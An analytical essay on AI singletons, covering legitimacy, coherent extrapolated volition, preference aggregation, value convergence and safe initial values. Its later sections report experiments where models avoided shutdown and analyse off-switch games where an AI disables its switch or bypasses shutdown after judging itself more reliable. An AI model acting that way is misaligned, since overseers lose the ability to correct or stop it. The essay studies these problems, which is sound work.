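The second step of the argument assumes a ruler who is separate from the ruled. A dictator or a superintelligent machine fits that assumption, but Bostrom's definition also includes singletons that depend on agreement among their members. A singleton of advanced cultures that share basic values, for example, would break up if those cultures stopped agreeing.

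A self-enforcing moral code also depends on agreement, but agents can agree to its rules without sharing the values behind them. Suppose an agent loses 3 units a year by following the code and gains 10 units a year from the better treatment members get if everyone belongs, or proportionally less if fewer do. Joining is worthwhile once more than 30% of agents belong, so even those who dislike the code then have a reason to accept it. If enough of them stopped complying, members would lose more than they gained and the code would collapse.

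Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) objects more broadly that no mind or political system is ever fully unified. A singleton would have to unify itself to be stable, because otherwise practicalities rather than its values would settle its internal conflicts. If this is true, even a dictator or a machine needs some agreement among its own parts.

The objection is persuasive for human rulers, who depend on generals and officials with ambitions of their own. It is less persuasive for a machine made of identical copies that check each other, although Ajayi and colleagues found inconsistent preferences in today's models, which suggests that such a machine wouldn't be unified automatically. Even if Palladium is right, the agreement it describes would be among the parts of the ruler and wouldn't have to include the people being ruled.

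Singletons too far apart to make contact can't harm or help each other in the ordinary way, so the first step gives them no reason to agree on rules. Some writers on decision theory think they might have one anyway. If two distant singletons each gave up 10 units to produce something the other valued at 50, both would be better off by 40. Each might do its part because it thinks the other is likely to reason the same way. In one such proposal, civilizations could use this reasoning to arrive at common norms, including respect for each other's boundaries. But neither singleton could ever check what the other had done, and the proposal expresses doubt that AI systems would automatically follow the norms.

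### Finding out what is right

A singleton that keeps perfect peace could still be enforcing the wrong rules. A participant in the debate about moral convergence imagined a world where 999,999 people get mild enjoyment from torturing a minority of 1,000. A singleton could enforce this arrangement without anyone ever disturbing it. Most people would think the arrangement monstrous, even though simply adding up preferences might favour it. If each member of the majority gains 1 unit and each victim loses 500, the gains come to 999,999 and the losses to 500,000.

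Other people's judgments can help a ruler avoid such mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how this works for juries. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are all copies of one person, the chance stays at 60%. If they judge independently but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful evidence only when people think for themselves and are more often right than wrong. Majorities have not met these conditions on some moral questions, such as slavery.

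A superintelligence might judge better than any jury. If so, people would have reason to trust it because its judgment was reliable, and its power wouldn't strengthen that reason. They would also need a way to tell that it was reliable before they lost the ability to stop it. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to solve part of this problem. Under CEV, an AI would do what people would jointly want if they knew more and had thought longer. Disputes about whose values a singleton should enforce apply to CEV too.

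One commenter suggested that an AI could avoid the question by setting up a world that runs by its own laws, defending it from outside interference and otherwise leaving it alone. The AI wouldn't need a theory of morality. The commenter admitted that this would solve none of the problems inside that world, which is a serious weakness. If the AI leaves the serial killer's captives where they are, it has in effect decided that protecting his independence matters more than rescuing them. It also has to decide what counts as a captive. Another critic complained that the word "singleton" draws attention to the mind at the top of a system and away from which of its other parts are conscious.

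Someone who fully accepted Gauthier's theory could object that there is nothing more to find out, because morality is only a bargain for mutual advantage and a singleton that gains nothing from bargaining owes people nothing. But by the same reasoning, it would be permissible to torture an abandoned child if nobody would ever retaliate. Anyone who thinks that would be wrong already believes that morality includes more than mutual advantage, and so has to say what a singleton would owe the powerless.

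### Justifying power to the people under it

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force can't create a right to rule. People give in to force because they have to, which is different from having a duty to obey. He added that if strength did create a right, the right would pass to whoever became stronger next. A singleton would never meet anyone stronger, so it could keep its position, but its subjects would have no more duty to obey it than to obey a robber.

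Later philosophers tried to remove bargaining strength from the idea of agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied that dividing shares in proportion to people's power to threaten was a conception of justice at all. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. It makes no difference whether they can do anything about the act. By this standard, the party left with nothing in the 100/0 division has as good an objection as it would with an army.

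It is less clear that justification requires *actual* agreement. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they have reason to do better than relying on their own judgment would. A wise and benevolent singleton might meet this condition for many decisions without asking for anyone's consent. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would reply that people lose something when they have no say, however well their ruler treats them.

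Neither side of this dispute gives any weight to the fact that nobody can overthrow the singleton. On Raz's account, its legitimacy depends on how well it serves the people it governs. If it later began to serve them badly, it would lose that legitimacy even though it kept all its power.

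## Does that argument sidestep real conflicts of value?

A singleton could stop people fighting without settling what they were fighting about. Suppose that half the world's governments ban killing animals for food and the other half allow it. Without a singleton, each government can enforce its own rule at home. A singleton has to ban the killing everywhere, allow it everywhere or let the two halves go on differing, and somebody loses whichever it chooses. Critics of the argument that a singleton needs nobody's agreement therefore object that creating one only shifts the conflict to whose values it will have. People have a reason to fight over that before it exists, and afterwards the losers have to live under values they reject.

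### Planning a singleton as an act of war

The fight could begin before any singleton exists, which is why Hanson compared announcing an AI takeover to declaring total war. By total war he meant one in which a side believes its enemy is committed to total victory, surrender is unacceptable, and every gain for one side is a loss for the other. That side then puts everything it has into growth and fighting, and tolerates little luxury or dissent. Hanson called such a war a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. People can see any big technology this way, and he urged them not to.

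Yudkowsky answered that his project hardly fit this definition. Surrender was unacceptable to him, but he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket, and he had nothing against luxury or dissent. He also thought that a total war should involve stabbing somebody at some point. Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant isn't trying very hard either, though an ant that understood might well call it total war. He added that a person who announced the plan to step on the ant, and badly underestimated how it could retaliate, might get hurt.

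Yudkowsky was describing his intentions, while Hanson was predicting how others would react, so both could be right. But Hanson also objected to the values themselves. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to follow CEV, a procedure for finding what people would jointly want, and hoped this would let well-meaning projects cooperate. Hanson said that a man can love Suzy or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and the love is his own in either case. In the same way, CEV would still be Yudkowsky's choice of values, and many people would not be grateful to live under an AI that carried out somebody else's values, however abstract.

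Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into three equal shares. That person and someone who grabs the whole pie are both doing what they value, but they are not morally equivalent. Hanson's reasoning would also imply that George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

This is a good answer to the charge that all choices of values are equally selfish, but a weaker one to people who dispute how many shares there should be. Someone who thinks that animals deserve a share, or that God's law is not ours to divide, won't regard an equal division among humans as neutral.

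A fair plan can still make war less likely. Suppose a government values a future run on its own values at 100 and a future ruined by war at 0. If it attacks the project, it has a 50% chance of building its own singleton, so an attack is worth 50. If it expects a fair share worth 80 from the project's singleton, it has no reason to attack. But if it thinks there is an even chance that the builders are lying and will leave it with 10, its expected share drops to 45, and it attacks.

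In one online discussion, a participant imagined a secretive group that said its singleton would benefit all mankind. He predicted most governments would bomb the group or seize its technology. He thought a project open enough to reassure everyone would leave no separate groups. Another participant said there were some people he would not try to kill even if they were close to succeeding.

Hanson admitted that he might seize such power himself. He pictured a dozen people around a ring that would make its wearer invincible. If they couldn't reach a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would grab it first if he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might treat this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

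### What would you do with unlimited power?

In *Not Taking Over the World*, the essay that prompted this answer, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that he already had unlimited power, and to say what he could do with it that would not amount to taking over the world.

Even doing nothing, which seems the obvious answer, is a choice, because someone who could cure every disease and doesn't has decided that the sick will stay sick. Yudkowsky had some respect for people who would do nothing because they feared destroying the world, and he agreed that it would be odd to say they had taken over the world. But he didn't think doing nothing was the best use of the power.

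An all-powerful ruler also loses the practical excuses that often let people avoid conflicts of value. An ordinary government can say that it watches its opponents because they might rebel, or that a law protecting everyone's freedom must also protect a deranged man who gives himself electric shocks all day. An all-powerful ruler has no rebellion to fear, and could write a law that protects everyone's freedom except that man's. It has to decide whether his freedom matters more than his welfare, and people disagree about that.

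Hanson said he would make no sudden moves, take advice and think very carefully. One commenter pointed out that about 100 people die every minute. Two others later argued over a similar delay. One preferred an AI that helped people become wise enough to choose their own future over an AI that simply gave them the same future, even if the first took three weeks longer. He compared the faster method to forcing somebody to move into exactly the house they would have bought. In a world of 7 billion people who live 70 years on average, about 6 million die in three weeks, and the other commenter didn't think the freedom to choose was worth that many lives. They agreed on the numbers and on where people would end up, so more information would not have settled the argument.

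Another commenter observed that no use of the power would please everyone. People who wanted a different utopia would hate whichever one the ruler created. Giving each individual whatever they ask for would destroy every collectivist and traditional way of life, and doing very little would anger those who wanted more help. A reader suggested getting around this by redesigning everyone's minds so that they were happy and approved of the result. The reply was that a lack of complaints afterwards doesn't justify the plan, since blowing up the Earth would also leave nobody to complain. Many people would hate the plan if they heard about it beforehand.

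### Ruinous competition or tyranny

Some people would accept a singleton despite these conflicts because they expect competition to destroy what everyone values. The best-known version of this view is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where Moloch stands for uncontrolled competition. Those who give up everything else for power get ahead, as with Bostrom's purely competitive minds. A central authority could stop this, but it might turn out to be a Stalin. Alexander called this a hard problem, and favoured a "Gardener" who rules the entire universe and optimizes for human values.

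The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, observes that Alexander is accepting a substantial risk of Stalin. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on unknown facts. For example, goodness might be only a slight handicap in competition, and very intelligent agents might coordinate well without a ruler.

Carlsmith also worries about a way of thinking in which agents differ only in what they value and how much power they have. On this view, a person who wants to run the universe for the good and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips are doing the same thing with different aims, and the only objection to the AI winning is that it has the wrong values. It is hard to see how this view makes room for the traditions of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances that people developed partly in response to tyrants. The usual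 argument for giving power to someone wiser also loses its force if anyone who gains power can make themselves wiser. The people who might hold power would then differ only in their values, and each is likely to trust their own.

Alexander's Gardener is supposed to serve "human values", but it would have to decide which values to favor and which to suppress. Even people who agree about the dangers of competition can therefore disagree about whether to appoint one. A group might value continued competition at 20, a singleton that shares its values at 100, and any other singleton at 0. It should then want a singleton only if its own values have more than a 20% chance of prevailing. A large group might think its chances are better than that, while a small religious minority would rather go on competing. If the singleton promised every such group 60, they would all have a reason to support it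 over continued competition.

### How coherent extrapolated volition works

CEV is an attempt at such a promise. It rests on a distinction between what people decide and what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

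A CEV-based AI would extrapolate from everybody alive in a similar way. It would ask what they would want under four conditions:

1. *They knew more.* Fred learns which box contains the diamond.
2. *They thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks has another week to think, and finds a simpler way.
3. *They were more the people they wished they were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and believes that he has good reasons. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI does not count the murder as part of his volition.
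4. *They had grown up farther together.* The AI models how people would influence each other, since nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI then looks for wishes that these improved people share. Their wishes can also change the method itself. If Fred would not want some part of his personality to count, the AI leaves it out, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

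Extrapolation can go wrong, so Yudkowsky proposed that three things should reduce how much an extrapolated wish counts. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is today.

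They reduce it more for wishes to make something happen than for wishes to prevent something. Suppose our distant, wiser selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

The number of people who hold a preference doesn't settle the matter either. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If each person's preference were weighted by its strength, 60 people with a strength of 1 would lose to 10 people with a strength of 7, by 60 to 70.

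### What the AI does when people disagree

Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI is meant not to intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later defence of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but can't agree on pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the paperclip maximizer but do nothing about the toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, the designers would probably have defined volition badly. But they couldn't just keep trying new definitions until one seemed to work, because after a dozen attempts, that one would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

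Yudkowsky also wanted a safeguard in case humanity's wishes were too chaotic. The young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt failed visibly and safely.

Leaving a disagreement alone favours one side when the dispute is about what to permit, though it works well when people disagree about pizza. If half of humanity would still want to ban killing animals for food after the extrapolation, and the other half would still want to allow it, an AI that stays out of the dispute lets the killing continue.

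Arbital's partial answer is that the strength of people's objections should count. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them anything else they wanted, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to stop them. Vegans would then have no need to seize control of the AI. But the same rule could help a small group that strongly objected to blasphemy or to other people's marriages. The rule is defensible only if such objections would fade once people knew more, which depends on how far reflection leads people to agree.

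Rivals might still accept CEV because it gives them a method to agree on before anyone knows the result. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let an experiment decide. If Alice wants the AI to extrapolate only her wishes and Bob wants it to extrapolate only his, Carol has little reason to support either of them, and all three might settle for extrapolating everyone's. This argument is most persuasive to people who think their own views would survive the extrapolation, and a religious believer who expects it to end his faith has good reason to refuse.

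### Why adding up preferences isn't neutral

Even one person can have inconsistent preferences. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We can still help this person by offering all three at once, or by letting them choose and making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

A group can get into the same tangle when every member is perfectly consistent, as Condorcet also showed. Imagine three groups of equal size that disagree about what a singleton should do with distant space. It could create as many happy people there as possible (growth), use the resources for people who already exist (comfort), or leave it untouched (wilderness). Each group rates the options from 0 to 100:

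| | Growth | Comfort | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Third group | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Total of the ratings | 110 | 160 | 150 |
| Total if each group has 100 points to share out | 72 | 104 | 124 |

The first and third groups prefer growth to comfort. The first and second prefer comfort to wilderness, and the second and third prefer wilderness to growth. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one. If the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides what happens to the universe.

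Adding up the ratings breaks the cycle, but the result depends on the scale. If each group rates the options from 0 to 100, comfort wins. If each group instead divides 100 points in proportion to its ratings, wilderness wins. Both methods treat the groups equally in some sense, and the preferences don't determine which one to use. The singleton also can't avoid taking sides by doing nothing, because the third group wanted space left alone.

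The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. With three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. A designer has to give up one of these, or use information about how strongly people feel and decide how to compare that strength between people.

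Majority rule can be dangerous even without a cycle. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies Condorcet's test for elections to an AI that acts on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. If one option would beat every other in a one-on-one vote, the test requires the AI to choose it. In the earlier example, the majority that enjoyed torturing 1,000 people would get its way if torturing them was its first choice, however much the victims suffered.

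### Moral parliaments and the problem of threats

Another approach is bargaining between value systems. In Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates negotiate. We can apply the model to disagreement between people by giving seats to groups instead of theories. A group that cares intensely about animals and very little about taxes can then give up its influence over taxes to get its way on animals, which a majority vote on each question would not allow.

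The result of any bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail, just as the division between a ruler and his workers depended on their fallbacks. In Bostrom's original version, if the talks failed, each delegate would have a random chance of becoming dictator. According to a 2023 note on Arbital, Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives far too much power to people who sincerely want others to suffer.

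Suppose that 1% of the population would create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Give ordinary people a value of 1 for the best future, 0 for nothing at all and −100 for hell. If the talks fail, they can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to create hell. If only 0.5% of people were this cruel, the others could expect about 0.5, and the cruel minority could demand about half of everything. So a lottery that seems fair because it gives each person an equal chance rewards a small group for being cruel.

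Yudkowsky, who signed the note, agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anybody who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. A different fallback, such as leaving every group alone with an equal share of resources, would remove this threat. But choosing a fallback requires judging what people are entitled to and which threats should count, and groups with different values will disagree about that too.

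### Would disagreement fade with reflection?

These problems would matter much less if people came to agree once they knew more and thought longer. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) lists the possibility that they would still disagree as one of CEV's main problems. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered his 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because it did not distinguish CEV as a starting procedure from CEV as a description of a nice place to live.

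In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) optimistically guesses that extrapolating his wishes alone would give nearly the same result as extrapolating everyone's, because he would choose to have the AI consult everyone. He expects that a small group may have to use AI to stop others from destroying the world, but he thinks it would be wrong for that group to decide how the future goes. Instead, it should end the emergency and then hand the larger questions to a process that allows moral growth. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any society, ancient or modern, to lock in its values.

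One commenter on the essay denied that all human values would converge. He borrowed a comparison from Alexander, in which several train lines share a track for many stops, and passengers on different lines have no reason to disagree until the tracks split. Similarly, someone who wants to create as many happy people as possible and someone who thinks it is wrong to create people at all can both support a hospital today. They would want opposite things from a singleton that could effortlessly fill a galaxy with people.

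More fundamentally, the commenter argued that there is no neutral way to extrapolate even one person's values. If Fred would accept whichever of two moral arguments he heard first, and then use it to dismiss the other, his extrapolated values depend on which argument the AI presents first. Fred may have preferences about how the AI should extrapolate his values, but those preferences are values too. The commenter didn't find this alarming. He thought designers should pick a good procedure and admit that it reflected their own values.

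A defender of Soares replied that the aim was to avoid favouring the people who operate the AI over everyone else, not to find a procedure free of human values. He expected people's views to converge strongly on grave questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, which people can decide for themselves. He also thought a Catholic and a hedonist might end up agreeing because, in his view, Catholicism is false and would not survive careful reflection.

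That last example weakens his argument that conflict can be avoided. He may be right about Catholicism, but over a billion Catholics would disagree. They would have to accept his prediction, or at least the risk that it was true, before the AI was built. They have little reason to support the project now for the sake of an agreement they would reach only after losing their faith.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, questions the optimistic view that today's moral disagreements are mostly about facts. In support of that view, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and people with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy. One reason for doubt is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A missionary and a hedonist both want to be rich, but they would spend the money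 differently, and a singleton that made everyone rich would reveal their disagreement.

Some philosophers think we should expect free people to keep disagreeing about how to live, which Rawls called reasonable pluralism. The evidence is complicated and people weigh it in the light of different experiences, so even careful, unselfish people can reach incompatible conclusions. Building on this idea, Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and give it to an AI. To find such principles, people might look for common ground in human rights, ask what they would choose without knowing their own place in society, or combine their views through a democratic procedure.

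Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough time to talk under ideal conditions. They would rather manage conflict than try to end it, by letting different communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and spreading authority over many centres.

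Neither side can test whether people's values would converge after thousands of years of reflection with perfect information. The decline of slavery is some evidence for convergence, although the societies involved were influencing, and sometimes fighting, each other. But a plan that works only if people converge is riskier than one that also works if they don't, which favours Gabriel's approach even if a good deal of convergence is likely.

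### What trade and separate lives can settle

Many conflicts can be resolved without moral agreement because people want different things. Suppose one group gets 90% of its satisfaction from land on Earth and 10% from distant galaxies, while another group has the opposite tastes. Splitting everything equally would give each group 50% of its possible satisfaction, but if the first group takes the Earth and the second takes the galaxies, each gets 90%. Similarly, the defender of Soares argued that most people's selfish wishes are about their own lives, and that the universe has far more resources than those lives need.

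Letting people live apart settles many more conflicts. A reader of *Not Taking Over the World* proposed a market of states, each with its own constitution. People could join any state that accepted them, and each state would get territory in proportion to its population. A few universal rules, including a right to leave, would override local law. Another reader warned that a state whose only punishment was expulsion would attract people who joined, broke the rules and moved on.

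A right to leave is itself a moral rule, and some communities think leaving the faith is a serious crime. The singleton would have to overrule them. It would also have to decide how much parents may teach or forbid a child who didn't choose the state, and when the child is old enough to leave. A communist state of volunteers would satisfy someone who wants to live under communism, but not someone who wants everyone to live under it, because that would require forcing people.

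Trade can sometimes settle a conflict about how other people live. Suppose one group gains 20 units from eating meat and another loses 100 from knowing about it. The second group can offer the first something worth 50 to stop, and both will be better off. This deal is possible because the objectors care more than the meat-eaters do and have something to give. If the meat-eaters believe that their religion requires animal sacrifice, and would lose 100 units or more by stopping, the objectors won't be willing to offer enough.

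The dispute over filling galaxies with people can be of this kind. If one side gains exactly as much from each new population as the other side loses, and neither cares about anything else, the two sides have nothing to trade.

Trade also depends on people already knowing who owns what. It doesn't protect the animals in these examples, which have no more to offer than the serial killer's captives did. Their fate depends on whether somebody with bargaining power cares about them, or whether the singleton's values rule out the deal from the start.

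## What would make the initial values safe?

A singleton's initial values are safe if they lead to a tolerable future even when its makers got some things wrong. Perfect values would be safe too, but nobody knows how to write them down. We can put four tests to any proposal:

1. *Error.* If the makers specify the values slightly wrong, is the result still acceptable?
2. *Revision.* Can people change the values once the singleton has power?
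3. *Disagreement.* Could people who reject each other's values all live under it?
4. *Checking.* Can anybody find out what the values are while it is still possible to stop the system?

A proposal that does badly on one test can make up for it on another. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious mistake in the values. If checks catch two thirds of such mistakes, the risk falls to 10%, and if later revision fixes half of the rest, it falls to 5%. But an AI that deceives its examiners will probably also refuse revision, and if revision fixes none of the remaining mistakes, the risk stays at 10%.

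### A friendly goal, written in advance

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) proposed making friendliness a superintelligence's top goal. He thought the goal would last because a real friend wouldn't choose to become an enemy. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, so he recommended building the machine with one explicit goal that everyone could identify.

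Bostrom would give all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, a significant share of the benefits. He thought that if the benefits are vast, the exact division matters less than making sure everybody gets something. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each person alive, so someone with a hundredth of an equal share could still live very well. Such abundance helps when people disagree about who gets what, but not about how others should live.

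A fixed goal is hard to correct if it turns out to be wrong, because the stability that protects a good goal would also protect a bad one. Bostrom pointed out that a well-meaning team could make a big mistake and end up with a paperclip maximizer. A subtler mistake could lead to a "false utopia", which looks good to us now but has irreversibly lost something people need to flourish.

His partial remedy was for the makers to ask the machine to estimate how they would judge different outcomes if they had thought about them for a very long time. Yudkowsky developed a similar idea, CEV, a year later. Getting this request right is a smaller job than specifying every detail themselves, but a mistake in it would still be permanent.

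An explicit goal would be easy to check, since someone could read it. But no line of code specifies the ultimate goals of today's language models. Their developers instead train them until they behave well.

### Accepting correction

A corrigible AI lets people correct it, change it or shut it down, whatever its other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the criteria that Nate Soares and three colleagues set out in 2015: the agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

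According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed one of their formal conditions, which was that any further agents the AI builds must also obey shutdown commands. They concluded that the problem was still wide open. An AI that improves itself quickly would build many further agents.

Corrigibility is also an odd property for a singleton to have. If people could switch an AI off against its will, it wouldn't be a singleton. A corrigible singleton accepts correction only because it wants to, so people's ability to revise its values depends on those same values. And if it always obeys whoever controls its off switch, that person or institution is arguably the real singleton.

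Designers could try to make an AI obey people by ranking obedience above its other goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), an agent has five separate goals, with its task always ranked last: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. If deferring added 5 points to a single score and finishing the task could add 10, the agent could sometimes score higher by disobeying. If deferring added 1,000 points and the task still added at most 10, disobeying to finish the task would always lower the agent's score.

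The paper proves that this works exactly for a single round. Over many rounds, it proves a limit on the chance of a violation, provided the agent has learned each goal accurately enough and plans well enough. That second result gives later rounds less weight, but a singleton might rule for centuries, and a 0.1% chance of disobedience each year adds up to about 39% over 500 years.

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments exaggerate how hard it is to make an AI shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request is also evidence of danger, because people who urgently want the AI off have probably noticed one.

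He also finds the experimental evidence of resistance weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

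The models may only have been trying to finish the task. But none of them could have caused serious harm or gained more than a few extra maths problems, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would yield if it stood to lose control of the world.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

Another approach gives the AI a reason to accept correction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out its three principles: the AI's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

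In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an AI would let someone switch it off. An AI considering an action can take it at once without asking the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Say the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to people and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

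0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

A well-informed human would allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The AI gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it doesn't value obedience for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

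The gain vanishes if the AI is certain. When it is sure that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting both yield 10, and the human has nothing to tell it. Human error also reduces the gain. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is down to 4 when *e* is one third. In general, if the AI puts probability *p* on the action being good, and acting is better than switching off, waiting is best when

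*e* < 20(1 − *p*) ÷ (10*p* + 20(1 − *p*)).

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, human never errs | Value of waiting, human errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

An AI that is 95% confident its action is good would act rather than defer to a human who errs a tenth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. A superintelligent singleton might judge all humans to be as unqualified to switch it off as the toddler is to switch off the car.

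Making the AI doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because an AI with too much doubt can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss from this doubt grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found a related trade-off. When people make mistakes, a robot that tries to work out what they want can do better for them than one that follows their literal orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* suggests that robots might decide for themselves when to obey, but lean towards obedience.

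The AI may also have better ways of learning than asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the point to argue that deference depends on what other information the AI can get. When the AI is 80% confident and the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. If the AI could disable its switch, investigate the question itself with a 1% error rate and then decide, that would be worth 7.88, so it would disable the switch to serve people better.

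This design therefore allows revision only while people know something that the AI can't learn more reliably without them. After that, they may lose little if the AI has understood their wishes correctly, but if it is confident and wrong, they can no longer correct its mistake.

### When a mistake hides itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how one programming error could have this result. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI counts the −50 outcome as +54.

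The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This leads to disaster in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the other 95% of cases could add (0.95 × 2 = 1.9). Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates that no sensible person would press it and so dismisses the order to shut down as one of the mistakes people occasionally make.

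Carey tried several repairs. If the AI is forced to shut down on command, people can order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will bypass the switch if it finds a way to. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty AI comply, but a working AI then shuts down too and does nothing useful.

A subtler fix is to give the AI, when it is switched off, exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if getting around the switch would leave the AI slightly worse off, but fails if doing so would bring even a slight benefit, such as letting the AI reuse the switch's parts.

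Carey wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on flawless values. That is good advice for a laboratory, but a singleton that tried to get around the module would presumably succeed.

Trained deference might cope with mistakes better than a fixed goal would. *The Veto Variable* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea of rewarding an AI in training for deferring and penalizing it for avoiding shutdown until deference becomes stable. Such an AI would help people find its remaining faults, so small errors would shrink. If each round of correction removed half of what was wrong, ten rounds would leave about a thousandth of it. But the deference has to carry over to situations unlike those in training, including having power over everyone.

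### Who gives the orders?

An obedient singleton is only as good as whoever commands it. Bostrom feared that a few owners would keep the AI for themselves, and perfect corrigibility would make this easier because the AI would accept whatever changes its commander made. The singleton would also have to stay safe under every new commander. If each commander had an independent 5% chance of doing something terrible and irreversible, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so is about 64%.

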